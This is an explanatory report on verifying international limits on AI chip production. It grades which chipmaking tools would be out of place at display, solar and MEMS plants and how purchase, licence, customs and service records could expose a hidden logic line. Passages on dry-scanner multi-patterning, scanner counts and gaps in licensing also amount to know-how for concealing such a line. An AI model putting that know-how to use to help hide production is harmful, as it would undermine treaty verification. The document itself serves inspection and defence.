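# Tool purchases and vendor service records as evidence of logic chip production at display, solar and MEMS plants

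## What chip plants buy and what records the purchases leave

Chip plants, or fabs, buy nearly all of their production machinery from specialist toolmakers. A fab specifies each machine before ordering it, the toolmaker's engineers assemble it on site, and the toolmaker usually supplies parts and repairs for years afterward. Each of these dealings leaves a record with the toolmaker, the buyer, a licensing office or a customs service. Export-control officials use such records to check whether a machine went where the buyer had promised. Inspectors under an international agreement could use them to check whether a factory makes what its owner declares.

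A limit on AI chip production is hard to verify if a state that agreed to it hides a production line in a factory with another official purpose. AI chips are logic chips, which compute, unlike memory, sensors, power devices or displays. Non-logic plants, which officially make display panels, solar cells or MEMS devices (micro-electromechanical systems, tiny mechanical sensors and actuators on silicon), offer plausible cover because they buy some of the same kinds of machine.

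Undeclared logic production would undercut the most practical way of policing an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that states track AI chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to find and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow. Their method needs a starting count of chips, which the parties could get from declarations backed by inspections or from monitoring fabs. Even a modest hidden line could spoil that count. Suppose a line starts 1,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 50 large chips and half of them work. The line would yield 25,000 chips a month, about the number that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, according to Grunewald and Phenicie (2023)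 in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Developers of newer models use far more, and an AI accelerator also needs memory chips from another production line, but a year's output would still leave 300,000 chips out of the count.

### How a plant makes a logic chip

A logic chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and ends as a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. The plant processes the whole wafer at once, so a single pass through a machine shapes every chip on it. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, an explainer from the Dutch lithography company, and each must line up with the one below to within nanometres. For each layer the plant repeats roughly the same loop:

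1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material on the wafer.
2. A coater spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film.
3. A scanner, the lithography machine, projects the circuit pattern onto the resist through a photomask, which works like a stencil. A developer then washes away part of the resist and leaves gaps in the shape of the pattern.
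4. An etcher removes the film where the gaps expose it, with reactive gases or chemical baths. The plant then strips off the remaining resist.
5. For some transistor layers, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts.
6. A polishing machine flattens the surface with a chemical slurry, and cleaning tools remove the residue.
7. Metrology tools measure layer alignment, line width and film thickness, and look for defects.

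The order varies from layer to layer, and measurement and cleaning recur throughout. The full sequence runs to hundreds of steps and can take up to four months from design to mass production. Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 500 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 61% of the chips would survive. The yield (the share of working chips) can be far lower at the start. Grunewald and Phenicie cite a reported initial yield of 10–20% for Samsung's first 3-nanometre process, against 60–80% for the rival process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This is why a logic plant spends heavily on metrology machines, which only inspect the wafer.

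The scanner limits how fine a pattern the plant can print. Shorter wavelengths of light draw finer lines, and *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) gives a range from 365 nanometres for simpler chips down to 13.5 nanometres for the finest details. Scanners that work at 13.5 nanometres are called EUV scanners, after the extreme ultraviolet light they use. Immersion scanners, the next finest, use deep ultraviolet light and expose the wafer through a film of water. Even the most modern fabs use EUV only for the layers with the smallest features and deep ultraviolet for the rest. A plant without EUV can still print fine layers by splitting one pattern over several exposures, but each one requires extra deposition and etching. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reached volume production of 7-nanometre-class chips in 2023, although no EUV scanner has ever gone to China.

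Engineers name each manufacturing generation, or node, by a length in nanometres, but the number no longer matches any dimension on the chip. US export rules treat logic chips as advanced if they are made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or if they use non-planar transistors, in which current runs through raised fins or stacked sheets instead of flat silicon.

### What display, solar and MEMS plants make

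Non-logic plants also build up thin films and remove parts of them, but on different materials and at much coarser dimensions, typically measured in micrometres. A micrometre is 1,000 nanometres.

| Plant | Typical product | What it works on | Finest features | How it makes patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Processors, AI accelerators | Silicon wafers 300 mm wide | A few nanometres | Immersion and EUV scanners, older scanners for coarse layers |
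| Display | Television, laptop and phone screens | Glass panels, the largest about 3 m by 3.4 m | Roughly 1.5–3 micrometres | Exposure machines built for large glass |
| Solar | Solar cells | Nearly square silicon wafers, commonly 182 or 210 mm | Tens of micrometres, for the metal lines | Screen printing and lasers, normally no scanner |
| MEMS | Motion sensors, microphones, pressure sensors | Silicon wafers, often 150 or 200 mm wide | About 1 micrometre and up | Older lithography machines |

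A display plant makes millions of simple transistors on glass, one or more for each dot of the screen, so it needs deposition, lithography and etching. A solar plant cleans and roughens its wafers, coats them with thin films and prints metal lines on them to carry the current. A MEMS plant carves moving parts such as springs and membranes out of silicon, often with deep etching. Market analysts therefore group the three industries' equipment together. TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Installed Base* breaks down machines in use by tool type and industry, with separate figures for chips, flat panels and solar.

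Display, solar and MEMS plants buy many of the same kinds of tools as logic plants, but the machines themselves often differ. An etcher with a chamber for a three-metre sheet of glass is of no practical use for 300 mm wafers, and a solar coating machine handles thousands of wafers an hour to tolerances too loose for processors. MEMS plants come closest to logic, since they work on round silicon wafers with closely related machines. Some of their tools could serve either use if the wafer size matched, but it often does not. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP about toolmakers' sales to China, notes that chipmakers use 300 mm wafers widely from about the 90-nanometre node down, and exclusively for logic at 40 nanometres and below. Unlike most display makers, those that produce tiny screens for headsets build them on silicon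 wafers, some of them 300 mm wide. Whether a machine would be out of place in each kind of plant therefore depends on the exact model.

### The toolmakers and the price of a plant

*Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts machines at 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, or $7–16 billion. Many machines cost $5–10 million each, while an EUV scanner costs nearly $400 million. A hidden line making 1,000 wafers a month would cost far less in total than a commercial fab, but more per wafer, because even a small line needs at least one machine of almost every type. Making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

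Most spending on chipmaking equipment goes to tools other than scanners, which dominate discussion of chip controls. Patterning took just over 26% of spending on wafer fab equipment in 2024, while deposition and the group of etching and cleaning tools each took more than 20%, according to figures from the market research firm Yole Group reported in DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion by 2030 for equipment and services*. A search of purchase records for scanners alone would miss nearly three-quarters of a plant's equipment spending.

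Seven companies from three countries supply most of the machinery. ASML, in the Netherlands, holds about 83% of the lithography market and is the only maker of EUV scanners. Canon and Nikon, in Japan, sell scanners mainly for older nodes and also make exposure machines for display panels. Tokyo Electron, also in Japan, makes coaters and developers as well as etching, deposition and cleaning machines. The other three companies are American. Applied Materials makes most kinds of tool other than lithography, Lam Research concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA makes inspection and measurement tools.

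The House Select Committee on the CCP estimates that five of these firms (all but Canon and Nikon) hold 80–85% of the world market, based on their combined 2024 revenue of $97.5 billion and total equipment sales of $117.1 billion. The estimate may be slightly high because the firms' revenue includes service contracts as well as machines, and their financial years differ. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the same top five for 2024 and 2025, in a market that had grown to $136.2 billion.

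Because a few companies dominate the market, they hold most of the sales and service records. ASML, for instance, sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, few enough for a company to track individually. The main gap is Chinese toolmakers, whose sales to Chinese plants don't appear in foreign toolmakers' records or foreign customs records. These toolmakers held only 3.2% of the world market in 2023 but 14% of their home market, up from 6% in 2020, and TechInsights reports that they have since gained from foreign suppliers' retreat.

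### One machine's records, from order to resale

Suppose an American toolmaker sells a plasma etcher to a Chinese plant whose declared product is MEMS. The plant first describes what it needs: the wafer size, the materials to etch and the number of wafers an hour. The toolmaker may run trial wafers in its own laboratory, then sends a quotation with the model, configuration, price and delivery date. The plant answers with a purchase order. Normally only the two firms see these papers, but governments can sometimes obtain sales data. The five largest toolmakers gave the House Select Committee on the CCP data for their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, from which its staff calculated how much each company sold to particular groups of Chinese buyers. The committee assumed the data were accurate.

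The next record is the export licence, if the sale needs one. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a Georgetown University policy brief, Khan (2021) argued that the United States and its allies should license exports of advanced chipmaking tools because they were the only suppliers. The United States adopted wide-ranging controls in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own in 2023. A US exporter needs permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when the machine is a controlled item, when the buyer is on a restricted list, or when the likely use is a restricted one such as advanced chips. The application names the buyer, the end user, the machine and its stated purpose. BIS holds the file and shares it with the other agencies that review it, and US law keeps it confidential from almost everyone else. An ordinary etcher for an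 unlisted MEMS firm may need no licence, in which case no file exists. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to require toolmakers to notify the bureau of their exports, which would fill that gap.

Exporting a machine creates customs records whether or not the sale needed a licence. The exporter declares the machine on departure and the importer on arrival, each giving its HS code (the international customs classification number), value, weight and the names of the parties. The two customs services hold these records. The public usually sees only monthly totals by code and country, though in some countries commercial data firms sell records of individual shipments.

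The etcher arrives in crates. The toolmaker's engineers assemble it, connect it to power, gas and vacuum lines, and run test wafers until it meets the contract's specification. Both sides then sign an installation or acceptance report, on which the last part of the payment often depends. The report places a machine with a known serial number in a particular building on a certain date. The toolmaker adds the machine to its installed base, the list of all its machines at customers' sites. The toolmaker and the plant each keep a copy of the report. Such a report is unusually valuable to a foreign government because US officials, as IAPS points out, need the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect a plant in China, while the toolmaker's engineers go in routinely.

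From then on the toolmaker keeps a service record: engineer visits, spare parts, software updates and remote connections. ASML, for example, employs support engineers who work inside its customers' fabs. The plant's own maintenance log can be more complete, because its technicians do much of the routine work, but the plant can also alter it. Competitors, researchers and most officials see neither record, but they can buy estimates. TechInsights models the number of machines in use from company data and interviews, and SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, compiles its members' monthly sales figures for seven regions and more than 22 market segments. A single hidden line would not be visible in these totals. SEMI (2026) forecast in mid-year that worldwide sales of wafer fab equipment would be $143.9 billion in 2026, so a billion dollars' worth of diverted tools would amount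 to 0.7% of one year's sales.

After some years the plant may sell the etcher, trade it in, strip it for parts or scrap it. A sale to a foreign buyer produces a new customs entry and perhaps a new licence application. A sale within the same country may produce only a private invoice held by the seller, the buyer and any broker. If the buyer hires the toolmaker to move and reinstall the machine, the installed-base list stays correct. Otherwise the list still shows the etcher at its old address, and the toolmaker may learn of the move only when the new owner asks for a part.

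## Which tools would be out of place at a display, solar or MEMS plant

A purchase order or service log for an immersion scanner would raise questions at a MEMS plant, because MEMS makers have no features fine enough to need one, whereas a plasma etcher has an obvious use there. Most chipmaking tools fall somewhere between the two. One way to rank them is by how many buyers outside advanced chip plants have a legitimate use for them. The fewer there are, the harder it is for a factory that claims to make screens or solar cells to explain the purchase.

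The US Bureau of Industry and Security sorted many tools by a similar test in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It kept one list for machines that serve only advanced nodes and created others for machines that also have legitimate uses at older nodes. These lists were meant to separate advanced chip plants from older ones, so they are sometimes a poor guide to which tools belong at a solar plant. For example, less precise immersion scanners are on a shared-use list because plants that make 28-nanometre chips need them, but no solar plant does.

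An inspector who took the US list for advanced nodes as proof of hidden logic production would wrongly accuse some MEMS plants, because some tools on the list resemble those used to make MEMS. The list includes etchers that cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute. The bureau listed them to cover equipment for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked memory chips, but MEMS plants cut deep trenches in silicon by much the same method. The list also includes cleaning machines that dry wafers with supercritical carbon dioxide, which has no surface tension and so does not pull fine structures together. MEMS makers dry delicate springs and membranes this way too, though usually in simpler machines.

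The table below grades seven tools by how hard a non-logic plant would find it to justify owning one.

| Tool | Job in a logic plant | What non-logic plants use instead | Honest buyers outside advanced chip plants | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanner and its resist track | Prints the finest layers that don't use EUV | Display: exposure machines for large glass. Solar: screen printing and lasers. MEMS: contact aligners and older steppers | Memory plants, 28-nanometre logic plants, some image-sensor plants | Very strong |
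| Selective etcher for silicon-germanium | Removes silicon-germanium from between silicon sheets | Display and solar: no equivalent. MEMS: etchers that remove oxide from under moving parts | Almost none except research laboratories | Very strong, but only the newest transistors need it |
| Silicon-germanium epitaxy | Strains transistors or builds stacks of sheets | Display and solar: no equivalent in ordinary products. MEMS: plain silicon epitaxy | Makers of radio chips and older processors | Strong |
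| Atomic layer deposition for high-k metal gates | Lays the film that separates a transistor's gate from its channel, and the metal above it | Solar: fast machines for aluminium oxide. Display: machines for moisture barriers. MEMS: small coating machines | Memory plants, 28-nanometre logic plants | Strong in this configuration, weak in others |
| Overlay metrology accurate to under a nanometre | Checks that layers line up | Display: alignment measurement on glass. Solar: cameras. MEMS: optical microscopes | Memory plants, some older 300 mm chip plants | Strong |
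| Electron-beam inspection | Finds defects too small for light to resolve | Display: cameras and electron-beam panel testers. Solar: cameras. MEMS: optical inspection | Memory plants, other 300 mm chip plants | Moderate |
| Critical-dimension electron microscope | Measures line width | Optical measurement and general-purpose electron microscopes | Power, MEMS and image-sensor plants, photomask makers | Weak |

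Each grade applies to a particular tool configuration, because a process name alone covers too many different tools. After the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first round of tool controls, a commenter objected that the control on tungsten deposition covered machines that had made chips at 90 nanometres and larger for more than two decades. Another control, on thin cobalt layers, covered tools in wide use at 65 nanometres. The bureau (2023) narrowed the tungsten control and dropped the cobalt one. It also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in several descriptions, since an old machine may be capable of a step that nobody buys it for. An inspector therefore needs to know a tool's model, its wafer size, the chambers fitted and the materials they handle.

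### The scanner and its resist track

No display, solar or MEMS process needs the resolution of an immersion scanner. MEMS plants print features of about a micrometre with contact aligners, which hold the mask against the wafer and copy the mask's pattern at full size, or with i-line steppers, which project the pattern onto one small area at a time with 365-nanometre light. An immersion scanner costs far more than either, too much for a plant to justify for features that large. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Lithography Loophole* (Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, 2026) that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024 for $5–7 billion, or roughly $55–80 million each.

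The manufacturer's name alone proves little, because ASML sells scanners for much coarser work. Its *Strategic report* for 2025 describes a new i-line model, the XT:260, which the company recommends for advanced packaging, image sensors, displays and photonics. ASML also still supports the PAS 5500, a lithography system from the early 1990s. Nearly all PAS 5500s remain in use, mainly for products that gain little from smaller transistors. A PAS 5500 is normal at a MEMS plant, and an XT:260 could be normal at a plant that builds displays on silicon wafers. A careless summary of the records would list either one only as "ASML lithography equipment."

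In volume production, the resist track, which combines the coater and the developer, usually stands beside the scanner and passes wafers directly to it. A track for immersion work needs extra steps to keep the resist and the water from contaminating each other, so its configuration indicates the kind of scanner next to it. A buyer might obtain a scanner through an obscure route and still order a new track through ordinary channels.

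Photoresist is another clue. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that a handful of Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist and adjust it with customers for the type of lithography, the node and often the feature size. Immersion resist would therefore be as out of place in a MEMS plant's orders as an immersion scanner. The orders would also recur, since a production line uses resist every day. But a plant that obtained resist from another Chinese factory's stock would leave no foreign record of it.

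Nanoimprint lithography can pattern chips without a scanner. A nanoimprint machine presses a patterned template into the resist, so it needs no high-resolution lens. Makers of optical films and some MEMS devices already use the technique, so the word "nanoimprint" on an invoice would not be alarming. The machine's alignment accuracy matters more. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists machines that align layers to within 4 nanometres and sets the most advanced group at under 1.5, whereas a machine that patterns a single optical film needs almost no alignment.

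### Tools that build the transistor

Epitaxy grows a film whose crystal continues that of the wafer beneath it. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so a silicon-germanium film beside a transistor's channel squeezes the channel and lets current flow through it more easily. For gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind, the plant grows alternating sheets of silicon and silicon-germanium, then removes the silicon-germanium. This leaves the silicon sheets suspended between supports, so the gate can wrap around each one.

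MEMS and power-chip makers buy epitaxy machines to grow thick layers of plain silicon, and LED makers buy them to grow gallium nitride. A record that lists only an "epitaxy reactor" could refer to any of these machines. Machines for growing silicon-germanium have legitimate buyers too, because some radio chips depend on the material and Intel put it in ordinary processors at 90 nanometres in 2003. But those buyers make chips and have no reason to run the process inside a solar plant.

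Atomic layer deposition is much more common outside logic. The machine lets in one gas, which sticks to the surface until no room is left, and then a second gas, which reacts with the first. Each cycle stops by itself after adding a fraction of an atomic layer, so the film covers the sides of a raised fin as evenly as the top. Logic makers use the process to deposit high-k insulators, usually hafnium oxide, which let the gate control the channel without leaking much current. They then add thin metal layers that set the voltage at which the transistor switches on.

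Many solar plants use atomic layer deposition to put a few nanometres of aluminium oxide on their cells, which stops charge from escaping at the surface. Makers of OLED screens, whose pixels emit their own light, use it for films that keep out moisture. An order for an atomic layer deposition tool is therefore normal at either plant. It becomes suspicious if the tool handles single 300 mm wafers under vacuum and has chambers for hafnium oxide and gate metals. The supplier's name can also mislead, since Jiangsu Leadmicro, a Chinese firm known for solar equipment, also sells chip plants tools for depositing high-k insulators such as hafnium oxide.

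Of these tools, selective silicon-germanium etchers have the fewest legitimate uses at display, solar and MEMS plants. To free the silicon sheets in a gate-all-around transistor, a plant must etch the silicon-germanium sideways and leave the silicon almost untouched. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls wet-etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The nearest equivalent at a MEMS plant is the release etch, which removes silicon dioxide from beneath a moving part, often with hydrogen fluoride vapour. It also works sideways and spares silicon, but it etches a different material with different chemistry.

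A silicon-germanium etcher would be the hardest tool to explain at a display, solar or MEMS plant, but its absence is weak evidence that the plant isn't making logic chips. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips use fins, which don't need silicon-germanium etching, so a hidden line copying SMIC's process could do without the etcher.

### Tools that measure the wafer

Logic plants need much tighter alignment between layers than display, solar or MEMS plants do. A plant whose smallest feature is a micrometre wide can usually tolerate layers that are 100 nanometres out of place, while the overlay tools on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list measure misalignment to better than half a nanometre. The bureau describes one type that sits inside the resist track, checks the pattern after development and can change the colour of its light in under 25 milliseconds. Another type measures the shape of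 the whole wafer before exposure so that the scanner can correct for warping. ASML's YieldStar machines measure overlay after development or etching, and the results are used to adjust the scanner's settings for later wafers.

Overlay metrology tools measure alignment errors so that the scanner can correct them, which makes records of these tools useful evidence alongside records of the scanner. A plant that splits one layer over several exposures has to align the exposures with each other as well as with the layer below. It could use an older overlay tool, but its yield would suffer, and the operator of a secret line would be reluctant to accept that.

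Electron-beam inspection scans a wafer with electrons, which reveal smaller defects than light can. The US list covers machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned 300 mm wafers. ASML says its latest model, which uses 25 beams, inspects advanced logic and memory chips ten times as fast as a single-beam machine. A solar plant has no use for these machines, but display makers do buy electron-beam equipment. Applied Materials sells them machines that test and examine circuits on large glass panels. A record of "electron-beam inspection" equipment is therefore inconclusive until someone checks whether the machine holds glass panels or 300 mm wafers.

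Critical-dimension electron microscopes, which measure the width of printed lines, get the lowest grade as evidence of logic chip production. Almost all kinds of chipmakers use them, and a MEMS or power-chip plant may have good reason to buy one. An optical instrument that reconstructs the three-dimensional shape of a pattern is harder to explain at such a plant, because the bureau associates it with fins and other non-planar transistors.

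### Plants with a good explanation

Micro-OLED displays, the tiny headset screens built on silicon wafers, are the hardest case. Sony and the Chinese display maker BOE both make them. Their light-emitting layers sit on a backplane, a silicon chip that switches the pixels on and off. A factory that makes its own backplanes has a legitimate use for silicon scanners, overlay tools and electron microscopes. It could also have one for an immersion scanner if its pixel circuits moved to the 28-nanometre generation.

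Many display makers don't make the backplane. They buy finished wafers from a contract chipmaker and add only the OLED layers, colour filters and seals, so they need almost none of the tools in the table. An inspector should therefore ask who makes the backplanes and check the answer against that supplier's deliveries. A plant that receives finished backplanes would struggle to justify buying an immersion scanner. Even a plant that makes its own would struggle to justify silicon-germanium etchers, since pixel circuits don't need gate-all-around transistors.

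Wafer size is also a weak signal, because power and MEMS makers have moved partly to 300 mm wafers. Infineon makes power chips on them in Dresden and in Villach, Austria. Bosch, one of the largest MEMS makers, opened a 300 mm plant in Dresden in 2021 and has announced that it will make MEMS sensors there. Companies have good reason to use dry scanners (deep-ultraviolet machines that work without water) and modern 300 mm etchers at such plants. The Bosch plant also makes application-specific chips, which are often partly or wholly logic. A MEMS sensor normally needs a small chip to read its signal, and a company that makes both may want to produce them in the same plant. These chips are usually generations behind AI accelerators, so an agreement would need to require plants to declare the node as well as the product.

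Display plants also have a legitimate use for laser annealing, a process used in advanced chipmaking. To make faster transistors on glass, many of them melt a silicon film with brief laser pulses so that it hardens into larger crystals. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists laser and lamp machines that heat a chip wafer for thousandths of a second, which activates the implanted atoms before they can spread. The display machine sweeps a long beam over a sheet of glass, while the chip machine handles a round wafer and controls the heating far more precisely.

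Searching purchases by corporate group can be misleading. Samsung Electronics owns most of Samsung Display and also runs some of the world's most advanced logic plants, so a list of the group's purchases would include every tool in the table. The Chinese group BOE controls HC SemiTek, an LED chipmaker that needs epitaxy machines. TCL, also Chinese, owns a large panel maker and a company that produces silicon wafers for solar cells and chips. Such ownership is not suspicious in itself. The delivery address matters more than the parent company, and if a chip subsidiary buys a machine that goes to a display plant, the delivery deserves an explanation.

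Advanced logic tools would be hardest to explain at a solar plant. A commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that its controls could cover solar-cell production because the early steps use semiconductor equipment, and the bureau replied that the controls generally did not. Solar and logic plants both use cleaning tools, furnaces and some deposition tools, but solar production needs nothing close to immersion lithography. A solar company could claim to be researching new cells, but that would hardly explain having an immersion scanner, a 300 mm gate-deposition tool and a sub-nanometre overlay machine in one building.

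### How the signal weakens at older nodes

To see why immersion scanners matter most at 28 nanometres and below, it helps to know what a single exposure can print. The standard formula, which engineers call the Rayleigh criterion, is:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can gather, and k₁ depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. For an immersion scanner with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nanometres. In a pattern of equal lines and gaps, the pitch (the distance from one line to the next) is twice that, or about 71 nanometres. A dry scanner with the same wavelength and an aperture of 0.93 reaches a pitch of about 104 nanometres.

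SemiAnalysis puts the smallest metal pitch in TSMC's processes at 64 nanometres for the 16/12-nanometre nodes, 40 for 7-nanometre and 28 for 5-nanometre. An immersion scanner cannot print any of these in a single exposure, but it can print the roughly 90-nanometre pitch of a typical 28-nanometre process, which is too fine for a single exposure on a dry scanner.

Plants without EUV go below the limit by multi-patterning. They can split one pattern over several exposures, or they can print coarse lines once, coat the sides of the lines with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two fine lines for every coarse one. Doing this twice gives four lines and is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The plant still needs extra exposures to cut the lines into useful shapes. SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, reports that SMIC's process, which uses multi-patterning, fits 89 million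 transistors into a square millimetre, close to the first 7-nanometre generations of Samsung and TSMC, and that TSMC's also used no EUV.

Quadruple patterning is another reason not to watch only immersion scanners. SemiAnalysis calculated that with it, a dry 193-nanometre scanner could reach the 40-nanometre pitch of a 7-nanometre process at a k₁ of 0.385, well above the physical limit. Older 248-nanometre scanners could reach the 64-nanometre pitch of a 14-nanometre-class process. The firm estimated that even doubling lithography costs would raise the price of a 14-nanometre-class wafer by only about 19%, which a determined government could easily afford. If this is right, a hidden line might use only dry scanners, which Infineon and Bosch have good reason to own.

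A dry-only line is possible on paper but would face practical problems. The self-aligned method makes parallel lines, but a chip also needs holes to connect its layers, and holes are harder to print and etch than lines, according to a technical post on SemiWiki. With a dry scanner, the plant would need more masks for the holes and cuts, each with its own alignment error. SMIC and TSMC both chose immersion for their 7-nanometre processes, so the builder of a dry-only line would have to develop in secret a process that the leading firms avoided, probably with poor yields.

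A line that used multi-patterning to avoid the need for an immersion scanner would also need more deposition and etching tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes carbon hard masks, tough films that protect the wafer during etching, as critical to multi-patterning. The buyer would therefore have to explain buying more carbon-film machines, atomic layer deposition tools and precise overlay instruments. According to TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, taking a finished chip apart shows its materials and the shape of its structures but cannot identify the tools that made it.

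The other signals weaken quickly as the node gets older. At 28 nanometres the transistors are flat, so the line doesn't need the selective etcher. Only some versions use high-k gates and silicon-germanium, and the plant needs immersion for only some of its layers. There are also far more legitimate buyers, since plants at this node make car controllers, image sensors and display driver chips. At 65 nanometres and above, a plant can manage with dry scanners, and its purchases begin to resemble those of a 300 mm power or MEMS line.

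Chip production at 65 nanometres matters little for a limit on AI chips, because a processor made at that node would be a very poor AI accelerator. The danger is that a buyer declares an older node for a machine and then uses it for a newer one. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC has tested a Chinese-made scanner, designed for 28-nanometre chips, on 7-nanometre work. ASML's immersion machines could be misused in the same way. The declared node of an immersion scanner therefore gives almost no reassurance, and a MEMS plant that says it wants one for older chips has still not explained why it needs one.

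### How many scanners a small line needs

The number of scanners follows from the number of exposures the plant must make and the number each machine can deliver:

scanners = (wafer starts per month × immersion exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × share of time productive)

A line that starts 5,000 wafers a month and exposes each one 40 times on immersion scanners needs 200,000 exposures a month. A scanner that handles 275 wafers an hour and works productively for 60% of a 720-hour month makes 118,800 exposures. Dividing the two gives 1.7, so the line needs two scanners.

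Published figures support most of these inputs. de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*, reported that ASML had raised the machine's speed from 250 to 275 wafers an hour because multi-patterning required more exposures. The American Enterprise Institute gives 275–330 wafers an hour for the family of scanners China has mostly bought. It also says a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, with a dozen or so critical layers that need two to four exposures each. Twelve such layers would need 24 to 48 immersion exposures, so 40 is a reasonable middle value.

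The productive share is an assumption. Scanners lose time to maintenance, test wafers and mask changes, and a small secret line would probably lose more than a commercial one because it runs small batches and cannot get outside help as freely. The pessimistic case below halves the share to 30% and uses the older speed of 250 wafers an hour. It also assumes that the 80 steps exclude repeat exposures, that twelve layers need three extra exposures each, and that immersion scanners do all 116 exposures. A sensible plant would run far fewer on its most expensive machines.

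| Case | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Productive share | Scanners for 1,000 wafers a month | Scanners for 5,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24 | 330 | 60% | 0.2, so 1 | 0.8, so 1 |
| Middle | 40 | 275 | 60% | 0.3, so 1 | 1.7, so 2 |
| Heavy | 48 | 275 | 60% | 0.4, so 1 | 2.02, so 3 |
| Pessimistic | 116 | 250 | 30% | 2.1, so 3 | 10.7, so 11 |

Rounding matters in the heavy case, where the builder of a line that needs slightly more than two scanners would more likely start a few less wafers than buy a third scanner. A cautious builder might still want a spare, since a line with one scanner stops whenever that scanner is down.

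Two rough checks suggest that the middle of the table is about right. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres with the hundred-odd deep-ultraviolet tools it already had. That is about one scanner of any kind per 1,000 wafers, or five for a 5,000-wafer line. The formula gives a similar total if the 80 steps include the repeated exposures, with two or three immersion scanners for the finest layers and two or three dry ones for the rest. The second check is weaker. An anonymous poster in *Chinese semiconductor industry*, a thread on the Sino Defence Forum, estimated that making 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres takes about ten immersion scanners, or one per 5,000 wafers. A 7-nanometre process needs more immersion exposures, so two or more per 5,000 wafers is plausible.

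A line processing 5,000 wafers a month would make 1.5 million working chips a year at the 50 chips a wafer and 50% yield assumed earlier. That is close to the target of 1.6 million logic dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) that the American Enterprise Institute attributes to Huawei for 2026. At a 20% yield, the low end of the institute's range for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the line would still make 600,000.

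Two extra scanners would be no easier to see in national totals than the whole line would be in SEMI's sales figures. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of nearly 90 immersion scanners for 2024 is an estimate, made by applying China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales to the 129 machines that ASML shipped worldwide. Two machines would be about 2% of that figure, well within the error. Even the eleven in the pessimistic case would be about 12%, and an analyst could easily attribute them to an expanding chip plant. China accounted for 33% of ASML's system sales by value in 2025, TrendForce reports. ASML sold 279 deep-ultraviolet systems of all kinds that year, down from 374 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. A yearly change of that size would obscure a hidden line's purchases.

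ASML's published accounts divide system sales only into logic and memory, so they don't show which sales were for displays, solar cells or MEMS. An inspector with only a total count of scanners would have to estimate how many China's declared chip plants need, and argue over utilisation rates and yields that only the plants know. A list of machines by type and address would avoid that argument, because a solar plant should have no immersion scanners.

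## What an export licence file would show

A licence application records a tool and its buyer in one government file before the tool ships. If a MEMS plant orders a machine meant for advanced processors, a licensing officer could be the first official to notice. But a file exists only when the sale needs a licence. Governments decided which sales need one with Chinese makers of advanced chips in mind, not chip lines hidden in screen or solar factories.

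### What an application contains

Suppose an American toolmaker wants to sell a silicon-germanium epitaxy machine to a MEMS plant in China. According to *Steps for Using the EAR*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to the US export regulations, the seller's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it and what else they do.

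The seller identifies the machine by its code on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of controlled goods. It chooses the code itself, though it can ask the bureau for a ruling. It remains responsible for a mistake, but if it wrongly concludes that it needs no licence, the bureau receives no application. Some codes depend on a single performance figure. A nanoimprint machine that aligns layers to within 1.4 nanometres has a different code from one that manages 1.6, and only the more accurate machine needs a licence for every buyer in China. An inspector should therefore check the code in a file against the machine's specification.

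The application then has separate entries for the buyer, the freight forwarder or warehouse that handles the machine on the way, the company that takes delivery and the end user, because these can all be different firms. In a simple sale, the MEMS plant would be buyer, recipient and end user at one address. An end user's address at an office or another company's factory would need an explanation.

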